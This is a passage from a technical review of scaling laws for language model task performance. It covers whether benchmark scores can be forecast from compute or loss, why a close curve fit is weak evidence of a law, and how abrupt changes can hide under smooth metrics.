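Gadre and colleagues concluded that the choice of text is not critical, but they were asking a different question, which was whether task error falls exponentially with loss. It did on all three texts they tried, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, which are largely web text. Their results also suggest caution about code, because the errors were often high when they forecast the loss of C4-trained models on programming languages. Forecasts of the same models' loss on German text were off by at most 7.6%, even though the training text had been filtered for English.

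### The same task in two studies

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with results from DataDecide, a suite that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 to study the choice of training data. They used 200 DataDecide checkpoints from models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters and measured every model's loss on C4. The two projects shared ten tasks, and three of them show how much the pattern can change.

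CommonsenseQA had a nonmonotonic curve in Gadre and colleagues' results and a clean one in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had a visible trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but none in DataDecide. MMLU improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

Lourie and colleagues attribute BoolQ's missing trend to the narrow range of losses among the DataDecide models. Suppose, for example, that accuracy rises by 10 points for each nat of loss removed, with random scatter of 2 points. If the models are spread evenly over 2 nats, the trend accounts for 89% of the variation in their scores. If they are spread over half a nat, the same trend accounts for only 34% and is hard to see on a graph.

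A narrow range cannot explain the irregular curve on CommonsenseQA, however, because the study with the narrower range found the clean curve. Narrow ranges can hide irregularity as well as create it, since a short stretch of a curve that bends or reverses can look straight. They are also an unlikely explanation for most of the 28 irregular tasks, because Gadre and colleagues' models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

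For CommonsenseQA, differences between the tests are a more plausible cause. The two projects used different evaluation software, and Gadre and colleagues' version offered fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing. The programs also differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples, and whether the model picked from a list or completed a text. The models' architectures differed too. Lourie and colleagues did not change these features one at a time, so they can't say which mattered.

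Some irregular curves may come from mistakes in the test data. The version of Social IQa in Gadre and colleagues' software, which they used for at least some of their experiments, had incorrect answer labels, so a model that got better at the real task could get a worse score. Lourie and colleagues noticed the error and left Social IQa out of their analysis.

They acknowledge that their evidence comes from two projects, which could share biases they have missed, and that it describes only current practice. They note that training neural networks was also unreliable until researchers learned how to set them up. They advise plotting the data and checking the fit for each new task and setting, because a law found in one study may not hold in another.

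### Where laws do hold

The main reply to the sceptical results was Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, whose short-range forecasts missed by less than 6 points on each of their twelve benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reconciles the two by saying that laws for task scores are generally much noisier than laws for loss, but that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when training is controlled.

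Twelve out of twelve is not directly comparable with 18 out of 46, because Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and fitted the law only to runs clearly above chance. They also trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics so that even the harder benchmarks would show progress. Their twelve benchmarks did not include BoolQ, CommonsenseQA or MMLU, the three tasks whose patterns changed between studies.

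Krajewski and colleagues say that their claims depend on the data mixture as well as on the compute threshold for each task. They did not vary the optimiser or test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They suspect that the exponents could change with the training recipe. Later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, could also change the relationship. They expect results on tests that combine many kinds of question, such as BIG-Bench, to look irregular even when results on their own benchmarks don't.

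The two papers are therefore compatible. A developer who keeps one recipe, uses one version of a test and starts from models clearly above chance has a fair prospect of finding a usable scaling law, but someone who picks a task from a large collection and plots whatever models are available will get an irregular curve more often than not.

### A statistic closer to the task

General text loss gives little information about any particular task, and accuracy does little to distinguish models that can't yet do the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) looks for an intermediate measure. The model reads a worked solution written by a human expert or a stronger model, and the researchers record its next-token probabilities. Even among models that can't solve the problem, some may predict the solution's steps better than others.

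The team computes ten measures from these probabilities, including loss, the rank of the expert's token, and whether that token is among the model's five most likely. It averages each measure over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain, for a total of 80 statistics. The weighting can change the result a lot. For example, if a model's top choice matches the expert on two common words but misses the crucial third, the plain average is 67%, but with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 it is 20%.

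The team tested forecasts by fitting curves to OLMo-3-7B's checkpoints from its first 80,000 training steps and predicting its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times as much compute. For each task, the team chose the one of the 80 statistics that was easiest to extrapolate within the early checkpoints. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

| Task | Expert-solution statistic | General text loss | Compute |
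|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new axis more than halved the average error, but it was the best choice on only five of the ten tasks. The team describes it as comparable on the others, which is too generous for ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. Each error was also measured on a single final checkpoint, so a value near zero may be luck.

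To forecast accuracy during training, the team would need to predict the statistic's later value and then use the curve to convert it to accuracy. The team tested the first step separately, on harder reasoning benchmarks, and the statistics followed smooth power laws. Extrapolating these power laws to about four times the compute gave an average error of 3% of the statistics' range over training. The team has not shown that it can forecast accuracy on those benchmarks, and all its forecasts come from one 7-billion-parameter model and a further-trained version of it.

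The same statistics were better than text loss at comparing models. A learned combination of them ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to, compared with 0.36 for text loss. The best single statistic also ranked pairs of training corpora correctly more than 85% of the time, using models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But the best statistic varies by use, and a developer who had to choose one before seeing the results might do worse.

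Van Adrichem and colleagues instead keep compute as one axis and add hint strength as a second. For hints that show part of a solution, their joint formula fits a whole family of models at every hint level with an average error of about 3 points. Separate curves for each model and hint level fit more closely, with errors below 2 points, but need many more constants.

### Predicting the curve without a formula

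The neural predictor in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, January 2026) forecasts accuracy without fitting a line. It is a 19.5-million-parameter network trained on 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each combination of 144 DataDecide training runs and 66 tasks. It receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, the compute between them, and the language model's probabilities on 256,000 tokens of text. It then predicts accuracy at later points, with an uncertainty range.

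The network had a lower average error than the logistic laws, but the two were given different information. Hu and colleagues helped the logistic laws by giving them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. But they fitted those laws to the training runs and did not update them with the early accuracies of the run being predicted, which the network received. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a flexible curve from the benefit of knowing how this particular run began. Early accuracies alone were not enough to beat the logistic laws, since an older network trained on general learning curves was also given them and did only about as well as those laws.

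A version of the new network without loss as an input achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the average loss gave no further benefit, while adding the separate token probabilities produced the remaining 10%. Past accuracy was therefore far more useful for predicting the rest of a run than the average text loss, which most earlier laws use.

The network also handled unfamiliar models better. The logistic and broken power laws made errors about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on new runs of familiar models (OLMo-Hybrid is not a standard transformer). When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from training, the network still predicted them better than logistic laws fitted to those tasks. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the measured scores, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right. It also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for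 the logistic laws.

All of this requires a training run that is already a fifth complete. The network can't predict a larger model's score before its training starts, which is the main purpose of a downstream scaling law. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, and some of these remained difficult to predict. Its average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, not much better than the 7.0 from always guessing the average accuracy of the training runs.

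## Why a close fit is weak evidence of a law

Much of the evidence for downstream scaling laws consists of graphs on which the points lie close to a line. This is less impressive than it looks, because some transformation will straighten any score that rises with every increase in compute. Suppose the score is Q = f(log C), where f always rises. Such a function has an inverse, f⁻¹, which turns each score back into the log compute that produced it. Applying the inverse to both sides gives

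f⁻¹(Q) = log C

If performance is a strictly increasing function f of scale, applying the inverse of f to performance and plotting the result against scale gives a straight line with a slope of 1. This is true whether f rises gradually or sharply at one particular scale. A straight line is therefore evidence of a law only if the analyst chose the transformation before seeing the curve, or if the line also predicts the performance of models left out of the fit.

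The inverse can't produce a forecast by itself. If the best model so far scores 28.7%, the data determine the transformation only up to that score, and the analyst has to decide how it continues. The logit and the double logarithm are two ready-made options, and they can look much alike below 28.7% but differ widely above it.

### Three good fits, three different forecasts

In the five-token example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss, so the accuracies follow the double-log law exactly. Suppose an analyst has only the first three models, which score 0.7%, 8.2% and 28.7%, and wants to forecast the scores of the fourth and fifth, which are actually 53.5% and 73.2%.

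| Curve fitted to the first three models | R² of the fit | Forecast for the fourth | Forecast for the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double logarithm | 1.00 | 53.5% | 73.2% |
| Logit | 0.98 | 78.7% | 96.6% |
| Logistic curve with a free ceiling | 1.00 | 34.1% | 34.5% |

The logit line has an R² of 0.98 but misses the fifth model by 23 percentage points, and an analyst could not have foreseen that miss from the fit. Converted back to accuracy, the line gives 0.8%, 5.9% and 32.5% for the first three models, with a worst miss of 3.8 points. On a 100-question test, the standard error is 2.7 points for the second model and 4.5 for the third, and the line misses each by less than its standard error. With 10,000 questions, the standard errors would be a tenth as large and the line would clearly be wrong.

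If the ceiling can vary, a logistic curve passes exactly through all three scores, but its forecast is worse. That curve levels off at 34.5%, so an analyst who believed it would conclude that the models had almost stopped improving.

The double logarithm is no safer when scores actually follow a logistic curve. Suppose the logit rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. Five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, might then score 1.1%, 4.7%, 18.2%, 50% and 81.8%. A double-log line fitted to the first three has an R² of 0.99, but it predicts 52% for the fifth instead of 81.8%.

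R² is a weak test here because a score can get a high R² mostly by rising. A straight line fitted to any three evenly spaced points that rise has an R² of at least 0.75, and R² is still 0.96 when one step is twice as large as the other. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) similarly warns that, in graphs of how common events of each size are, a fitted power law can account for much of the variance even when the data don't follow a power law.

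Psychologists had a similar argument about their own theories. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, objected that a good fit doesn't show how many other results the theory could have fitted, how precisely the data rule out the results it couldn't fit, or how likely those results were in the first place. Critics responded with six theories that they said had first won support through good fits alone. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts three, including Kepler's, as good practice because it was clear which observations would have contradicted them, but rejects the three from psychology as flawed. By that standard, the logit line in the table has little support, since almost any three rising scores would have fitted it fairly well.

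### Searching until something fits

An analyst who wants a line can choose among four scores, four laws, three estimates of the chance level and three rules for dropping weak models. These choices give 144 combinations, and a reader usually sees only one.

Correctly predicting a larger model's score is also weak evidence of a law if the analyst used that score to choose among candidate laws. Suppose an unsuitable law has a one-in-ten chance of landing within a point of the score by luck. If the analyst tries ten such laws and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Real candidates share the same data, so the figure would be lower, but the score is still not an independent test of the chosen law.

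Selecting tasks has the same effect. Lourie and colleagues classed 39% of their tasks as predictable, and in a paper that showed only those tasks, the law would seem to have no exceptions.

Dropping runs is harder to judge. In the example, a logit line through all five models has an R² of 0.95. Leaving out the smallest model raises this to 0.98, which makes the wrong law look better, but it also brings the forecast for a sixth model down from 95% to 91%, closer to its true accuracy of 85.5%. There are good reasons to leave out some small models, because they can follow a different trend from large ones and those near chance are noisy. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, describes studies that dropped their smallest models, their early checkpoints or runs that had done unusually badly. A rule such as "leave out the first 10% of training"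 is easy to defend if the researchers set it beforehand, but removing whichever runs lie furthest from the line will improve the fit of almost any law.

### Extra constants and narrow ranges

Adding constants to a formula lets it follow the data more closely, whether or not the constants correspond to anything real. The unified law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2026 has separate parts for good learning, overfitting and badly chosen settings such as the learning rate, and each part can have its own slopes and breaks. A formula this flexible could fit many different surfaces, so its close fit to the runs it was fitted to is poor evidence of a law. Caballero and colleagues therefore rightly include held-out points in every graph of their results.

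A formula with more constants can still predict better. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* has eight constants, three more than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, because it also covers repeated data and overfitting. The paper tested it against five other formulas on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. It had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. However, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* suggests that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than researchers usually assume.

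A narrow range of runs makes surplus constants more dangerous, and the range can be narrow even when compute varies a lot. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine studies that train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D = kN and the exponents α and β are equal, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula becomes

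L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets, not A and B separately. For example, with 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.3, A = 400 and B = 400 give the same losses as A = 200 and B = 891. The two pairs give different predictions at other ratios. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first predicts 26% more excess loss than the second. This problem arises in practice because fitted exponents are often nearly equal, which makes the two terms almost interchangeable.

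The range of the data can even determine what a fitted law predicts. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At large compute, the predicted best ratio was below 18 when they used only runs with ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they used only runs with ratios of 22 or more. Both subsets exclude the usual rule-of-thumb ratio of 20.

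*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* uses smaller runs to forecast runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs in midtraining, the phase between the bulk of pretraining and any final tuning. Readers can change the maximum compute of the runs used in the fit. Lowering it to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs makes the forecasts worse, and lowering it further makes the fit collapse.

### How logarithms shrink a miss

Logarithmic axes can make a bad forecast look good. On a graph 9 cm high, with accuracy on a log scale from 0.1% to 100%, a model that scores 40% when the line predicts 48% is only 2.4 mm from the line. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, it would be 7.2 mm away. The log scale has the opposite effect on misses near the bottom, where 0.2% and 0.4% are 9 mm apart, compared with 0.2 mm on the ordinary scale.

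The same distortion occurs when an analyst takes logarithms and then uses ordinary linear regression. Li and colleagues found this approach very common and generally advise against it because it exaggerates the effect of errors at small values. When task scores are fitted on a log scale, the weakest and noisiest models therefore have the most influence on the line.

Errors in log units also need translating. *Practical Scaling Laws* measures errors as differences in the log of the loss. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own data, their formula missed the highest-compute runs by a typical 0.023, or about 2.3% of the loss. That sounds negligible. But suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, the floor is 1.8, and accuracy on some task is

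Q = exp(−5 × (L − 1.8))

The model's accuracy is then 37%. The predicted accuracy is 29% if the forecast loss is 2.3% too high, and 46% if it is 2.3% too low. The predictions miss by this much because accuracy depends on the excess loss, which is only 0.2 nats, and the error in the forecast loss is nearly a quarter of that.

### Equally good fits that disagree at scale

Fitting one formula to one set of runs may still produce different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far apart the predictions of nearly equally good fits can be. They call this a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many different models explain the same data about equally well.

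One simulation used ten made-up losses for budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2% random noise. The underlying curve was two power laws joined end to end, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it. Two sets of constants for the usual power law with a floor, E + A/C^α, fitted these losses almost equally well, with fitting errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest budget, however, the two fitted curves implied a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

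Mlodozeniec and Frei also calculated the range of predictions from all fits within 1% of the best one. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, the predicted loss runs from 0.12 to 0.24. The curve that generated the data gives about 0.045 at that scale, well below the range. The data bend because the exponent changes, but the formula can fit a bend only with a higher floor, so every good fit wrongly predicts a slowdown. Checking all the near-equal fits therefore shows how ambiguous a formula is, but not whether it is the wrong formula.

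To guarantee that they had missed no good fit, they searched by elimination. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise its predictions for the measured runs. Within any block of possible constants, the predictions are therefore lowest when every constant is at its minimum and highest when every constant is at its maximum. If even the most favourable values between those two predictions would fit worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the block. Otherwise, it splits the block in two and tests each half.

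The team then studied four real sets of 81 to 149 runs each, from Hoffmann and colleagues, Meta's work on Llama 3, Delphi's smaller models and Apple. The team fitted the five-constant formula to each set with roughly the standard procedure, which starts a local search from thousands of points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other values of the constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest budget, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss.

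Some of that spread comes from poor fitting. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and a better fit would leave fewer equally good alternatives. For these larger formulas, a search guaranteed to find the extremes at such fine tolerances took too much computing power, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search. The true spread is therefore at least as wide as the one they found. They also didn't account for the slight variation in each run's loss between random seeds.

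These factors are worst cases, not likely errors. The Delphi team forecast its largest model's loss to within 0.2% across a 300-fold gap, even though a wide range of fits to its smaller runs was possible. That range is still a concern for task scores, which are harder to forecast than pretraining loss.

### What papers report

Li and colleagues' survey suggests that readers often can't check for these problems. It covers 51 papers on language, vision, speech and other fields, 45 of which describe their trend with a formula.

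| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of how the models were trained | 40 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most of the papers that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most reported no meaningful check of their law. Most of the rest checked it by extrapolating to models a few orders of magnitude larger, which is the more informative kind of check.

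Li and colleagues' refits show that some of the missing details matter more than others. Using one learning rate for every model size instead of tuning it changed the law dramatically. Removing the largest models caused a major shift, as did changing the starting values for the search on some data. When they fitted their own runs, the most thorough search gave the law furthest from Hoffmann and colleagues'. Estimating compute with the 6ND rule made no visible difference.

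They offer a checklist covering the formula, the training, the data collection and the fitting. Its items include whether researchers modified the raw scores, for example by taking logarithms, and whether they dropped any points. They add that following their recommendations can't guarantee a good fit. Disclosing these choices lets other people find mistakes, but the forecast can still be inaccurate.

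### A test that a wrong law could fail

A sound test has to give a wrong law a fair chance to fail:

1. Before looking at the larger models, the researchers write down the score, the formula, the chance level, any ceiling, and the rules for dropping runs or tasks.
2. They leave the largest models out of the fit, with a compute gap as wide as the one the law will have to cross in use, and don't use those models to choose between formulas.
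3. They report errors in the original units, such as percentage points of accuracy, for every task they planned to forecast.
4. They fit rival formulas to the same runs and show those forecasts too.
5. They give an interval with each forecast and say which sources of error it covers.

In the five-token example, one held-out model would be enough to distinguish the two lines. The logit line predicts a score of 79% for the fourth model, and the double-log line predicts 54%. On a 100-question test, the standard error at 54% is 5 points, so a score near 54% would rule out the logit line despite its R² of 0.98.

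Different methods of calculating intervals account for different errors. *Practical Scaling Laws* refits each formula to 200 random resamples of the runs, which shows how much the result depends on the particular runs in the fit. Such an interval can be narrow around a wrong answer because every refit uses the same formula. Comparing rival formulas exposes some of that error, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's ranges show when one formula allows many answers.

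The best examples of advance commitment come from Marin, the group behind Delphi. Marin released model checkpoints, the data behind every graph, and several runs with different random seeds at the held-out sizes, all listed on the page for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Outsiders can therefore fit their own formulas to the same runs, as Mlodozeniec and Frei did.

Marin registered another forecast in spring 2026, this time for a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. According to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), the group predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch, and the finished model's loss was lower. That difference is still a forecasting error, and anyone can measure it because the prediction was registered. Both registered forecasts were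 for loss, though, and a model can match its predicted loss while its task scores differ from what was expected.

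## Real changes that a smooth measure can hide or fail to remove

An analyst's choices can produce a jump or a straight line, but a smooth curve does not rule out an abrupt change. A smooth measure can average a sudden change away, or improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Some sharp changes also remain when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous score.

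Whether such a case counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' metric explanation depends on what "abrupt" means. Their explanation concerns the first row of this table.

| What changes abruptly | Where it would show | Effect of switching to a continuous metric |
|---|---|---|
| A score, from one model size to the next | A benchmark curve | Often removes the jump |
| The rate of improvement | A bend in the curve, with or without a jump | Removes the bend only if the scoring caused it |
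| The outcome of training | Scores of models that differ only in their random seed | Removes the split only if the scoring caused it |
| A skill, during one training run | Scores on a narrow set of examples over time | Can leave the change visible, though averaging over examples may hide it |
| The network's internal workings | Its weights and activations | None, since the metric scores only outputs |
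| The use people make of a model | Their decisions | None |

### Better probabilities and the same answers

Suppose two models guess on a test with two options per question. They pick the same options and are right half the time, but one gives each pick a probability of 99% and the other only 60%.

| | Overconfident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average log-probability of the right option | −2.31 | −0.71 |
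| Average log-probability of the wrong option | −2.31 | −0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The log-probability of the correct answer is 1.6 nats higher for the second model, which would look like solid progress when plotted. But the log-probability of the wrong option has risen by the same amount, so the second model is less overconfident but no better at telling the right option from the wrong one.

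Wei and colleagues saw this pattern on the three multiple-choice tasks among the six where loss had improved while scores stayed flat. The loss on the wrong answers fell along with the loss on the right ones. They explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so both averages improved even after normalising across the options. At some scale the two averages separated, and accuracy rose substantially there. (One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.)

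Models B and C in the photosynthesis example show the same thing without normalisation. Model C gives the right option twice the probability that model B does, but both choose oxygen.

These cases limit how much the choice of metric can explain. A smooth loss curve shows that something improved while accuracy was flat, but that improvement may not have brought the models any closer to choosing the right answer.

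### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier scores that had removed the jumps from LaMDA's results. On a four-option test with right answers spread evenly, a model that always gives the first option 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is no evidence of ability. Du and colleagues suspect that the published LaMDA scores were divided by the number of options, which would put chance at 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks. If so, only the largest model beat chance on any of the four tasks.

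They also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted scores on twelve tasks against pretraining loss. They added 28 smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All runs used the same text, tokenizer and architecture, and results from models of different sizes fell on the same curves.

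On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance or close to zero until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then rose. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. The probability had the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier but was no better than 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold.

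From this they propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold and loss falls with the number of parameters as E + (N₀/N)^α, the ability appears at

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

This formula is sensitive to small errors. If α is 0.3 and η − E is 0.35 rather than 0.40, the ability appears in a model with 56% more parameters.

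The result is good evidence that a continuous metric does not always remove a flat start, but several things weaken it:

- The continuous metrics covered only the two multiple-choice exams. GSM8K was scored by exact match, where the metric explanation already predicts a flat start.
- The four thresholds are less independent than they look, because two of the tasks are versions of the other two.
- None of the 28 smaller runs rose clearly above chance on these tasks, so the thresholds rest on three training runs.
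- A flat average can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions, as Wu and Lo found on MMLU.

Another possibility is that the models were learning to handle the test format, since Bhagia and colleagues saw sharp rises when models had to answer by letter and much smoother ones when they did not. Du and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions.

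Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve's slope changed there but the score did not jump. A smooth curve with a very shallow start could look much the same. At 25% accuracy, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346, so the accuracy curves cannot rule out a slow early rise. The loss threshold will not transfer to other models, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer.

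### Success that rises faster than the double-log law

A jump on an ordinary graph may be regular after a transformation. Berti and colleagues cite a striking jump in Ganguli and colleagues' (2022) figures for three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. A double-log line through the first two scores predicts 72% for the third. If the 1% was rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, the prediction lies between 63% and 81%. The law therefore predicts most of this jump, given how much larger the third model is than the second.

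Hu and colleagues, who developed PassUntil to measure tiny success rates, wanted a definition of emergence that would exclude such cases. They take

F = log(−log(success rate))

and plot it against the logarithm of the number of parameters. If F falls in a straight line, the task obeys the double-log law. If F falls ever more slowly, growth is weaker than the law. If F falls ever faster, they call it *accelerated emergence*.

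They found it on five of the eight unusual-pattern tasks described earlier. In one, the model must turn 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and in another the minus sign means plus, so 10 − 10 is 20. Each test had only 20 questions.

The usual suspect would be tasks with several steps, where everything has to go right. But Hu and colleagues' proof about chains of reasoning steps shows that this bends the curve the other way. If each step follows the double-log law with its own exponent αᵢ, the negative logs add up, and

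F = log(Σ cᵢN^(−αᵢ))

The slope of F is minus the average of the exponents, weighted by each step's share of the total −log. The second derivative of F is the weighted variance of the exponents, which cannot be negative.

They prefer the idea that a network contains several *circuits*, any of which can solve the task. A circuit is a group of components that carries out a particular computation. One that is useless in small models may improve quickly and overtake the others. The next table gives the −log of the success rate for two imaginary circuits, A and B. The later columns combine these numbers in three ways.

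| Model size | A | B | Both must succeed | The better one counts | Average of two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 8.69 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4.68 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

When both circuits must succeed, −log falls by a factor of 3.3, then 3.0, then 2.7, so growth slows. When only the better circuit counts, it falls by factors of 2, 2 and then 4. Hu and colleagues describe this second case as majority voting, though their theorem takes the single best circuit. For their fits, they used a softer blend of two circuits.

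The last column shows a rival explanation. If A and B are two questions on one test and each follows the law, their average success rate also accelerates, with factors of 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8. At very low scores, nearly all the successes come from whichever question is easier at that size. Hu and colleagues fitted only averages on these tasks, assuming the questions were similar.

Their fits matched the data better than the double-log law did, but a fit with two circuits uses four constants where that law uses two, and they had at most seven models to fit. They call their validation "superficial" and say it remains unknown whether the mechanism is real. They did not use these curves to forecast a larger model's performance. Such forecasts would be risky if the hypothesis is right, because a stronger circuit could take over at a scale larger than any they tested.

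The definition also depends on the choice of transformation. Every logistic curve counts as accelerated emergence, even though its logit rises at a constant rate. In the earlier example, the logit rose by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, while −log accuracy fell by factors of 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.4.

This evidence does not refute the metric explanation, since the curves have no jump. But it gives less reason to expect that finer measurement will reveal one simple law behind every apparent emergence. It also makes compounding over steps or tokens an unlikely cause of this bend.

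### Training runs that succeed or fail

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues review, studied what happens when researchers repeat the training many times and change only the *random seed*, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

Researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size to count or to add, then tested them on sequences longer than those they had trained on. Near the size where the ability appears, the scores formed two groups, with few in between. Some runs had learned a method that worked on long sequences, and others had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

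Suppose a failed run always scores 5%, and successful runs have the scores below.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 31% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% | 73% |

Someone who trains one model per size might get scores of 5%, 5%, 80% and 90%, and report that an ability appeared suddenly. With different seeds, the same experiment could give 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. There is a 54% chance of a single clean jump somewhere in the series and a 4% chance of the smooth series. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one.

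Averaging over seeds produces a smooth curve but hides the two groups. At the third size the mean is 50%, although no run scores near 50%. A developer about to train one large model needs to know the chance of failure, which the mean does not show.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a standard benchmark. To avoid pretraining dozens of models, they took two small Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the part that outputs token probabilities. They then continued training on a mixture of web text and MMLU-style questions, using 80 random seeds for the smaller model. The scores again formed groups. In another experiment, models were trained to turn statements into questions. Runs with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most runs with six layers scored 100%, but some applied a simpler, wrong rule and scored 0%.

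The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with loss. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from a single peak, gave p-values below 0.001 when MMLU-style questions made up 10% or 20% of the training mixture. Loss also separated some weak runs that accuracy had grouped together. Scoring with a threshold therefore cannot fully explain the groups on these tasks.

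The results also fit poorly with the opposite view, that the ability switches on at a single size, because the chance of success changes gradually with scale. The shape of the distribution did change abruptly, from one group to two. This happened at a smaller size than the one where most runs began to succeed, and Zhao and colleagues interpret that smaller size as the minimum capacity the task requires.

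It is unclear how often large pretraining runs split like this. The models were small, most of the tasks were artificial, and resetting part of a trained network is an unusual way to vary a seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different pretraining runs, although some runs differ substantially.

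Continuous measures can also change sharply for reasons other than random seeds. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found sudden transitions in how much the models learned about the people, one as model size increased and another as the share of biographies increased. Both were visible in the validation loss. This is direct evidence against the strongest version of the metric explanation, that sharp changes always come from thresholds in the scoring.

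### Sudden learning under a smooth average

A single model can also change abruptly while it trains. The best-known case is the *induction head*, a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", it looks back to the first "A B" and predicts "C". As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form in a short window, at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. They measured how much extra context helps the model by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. This difference changed sharply in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

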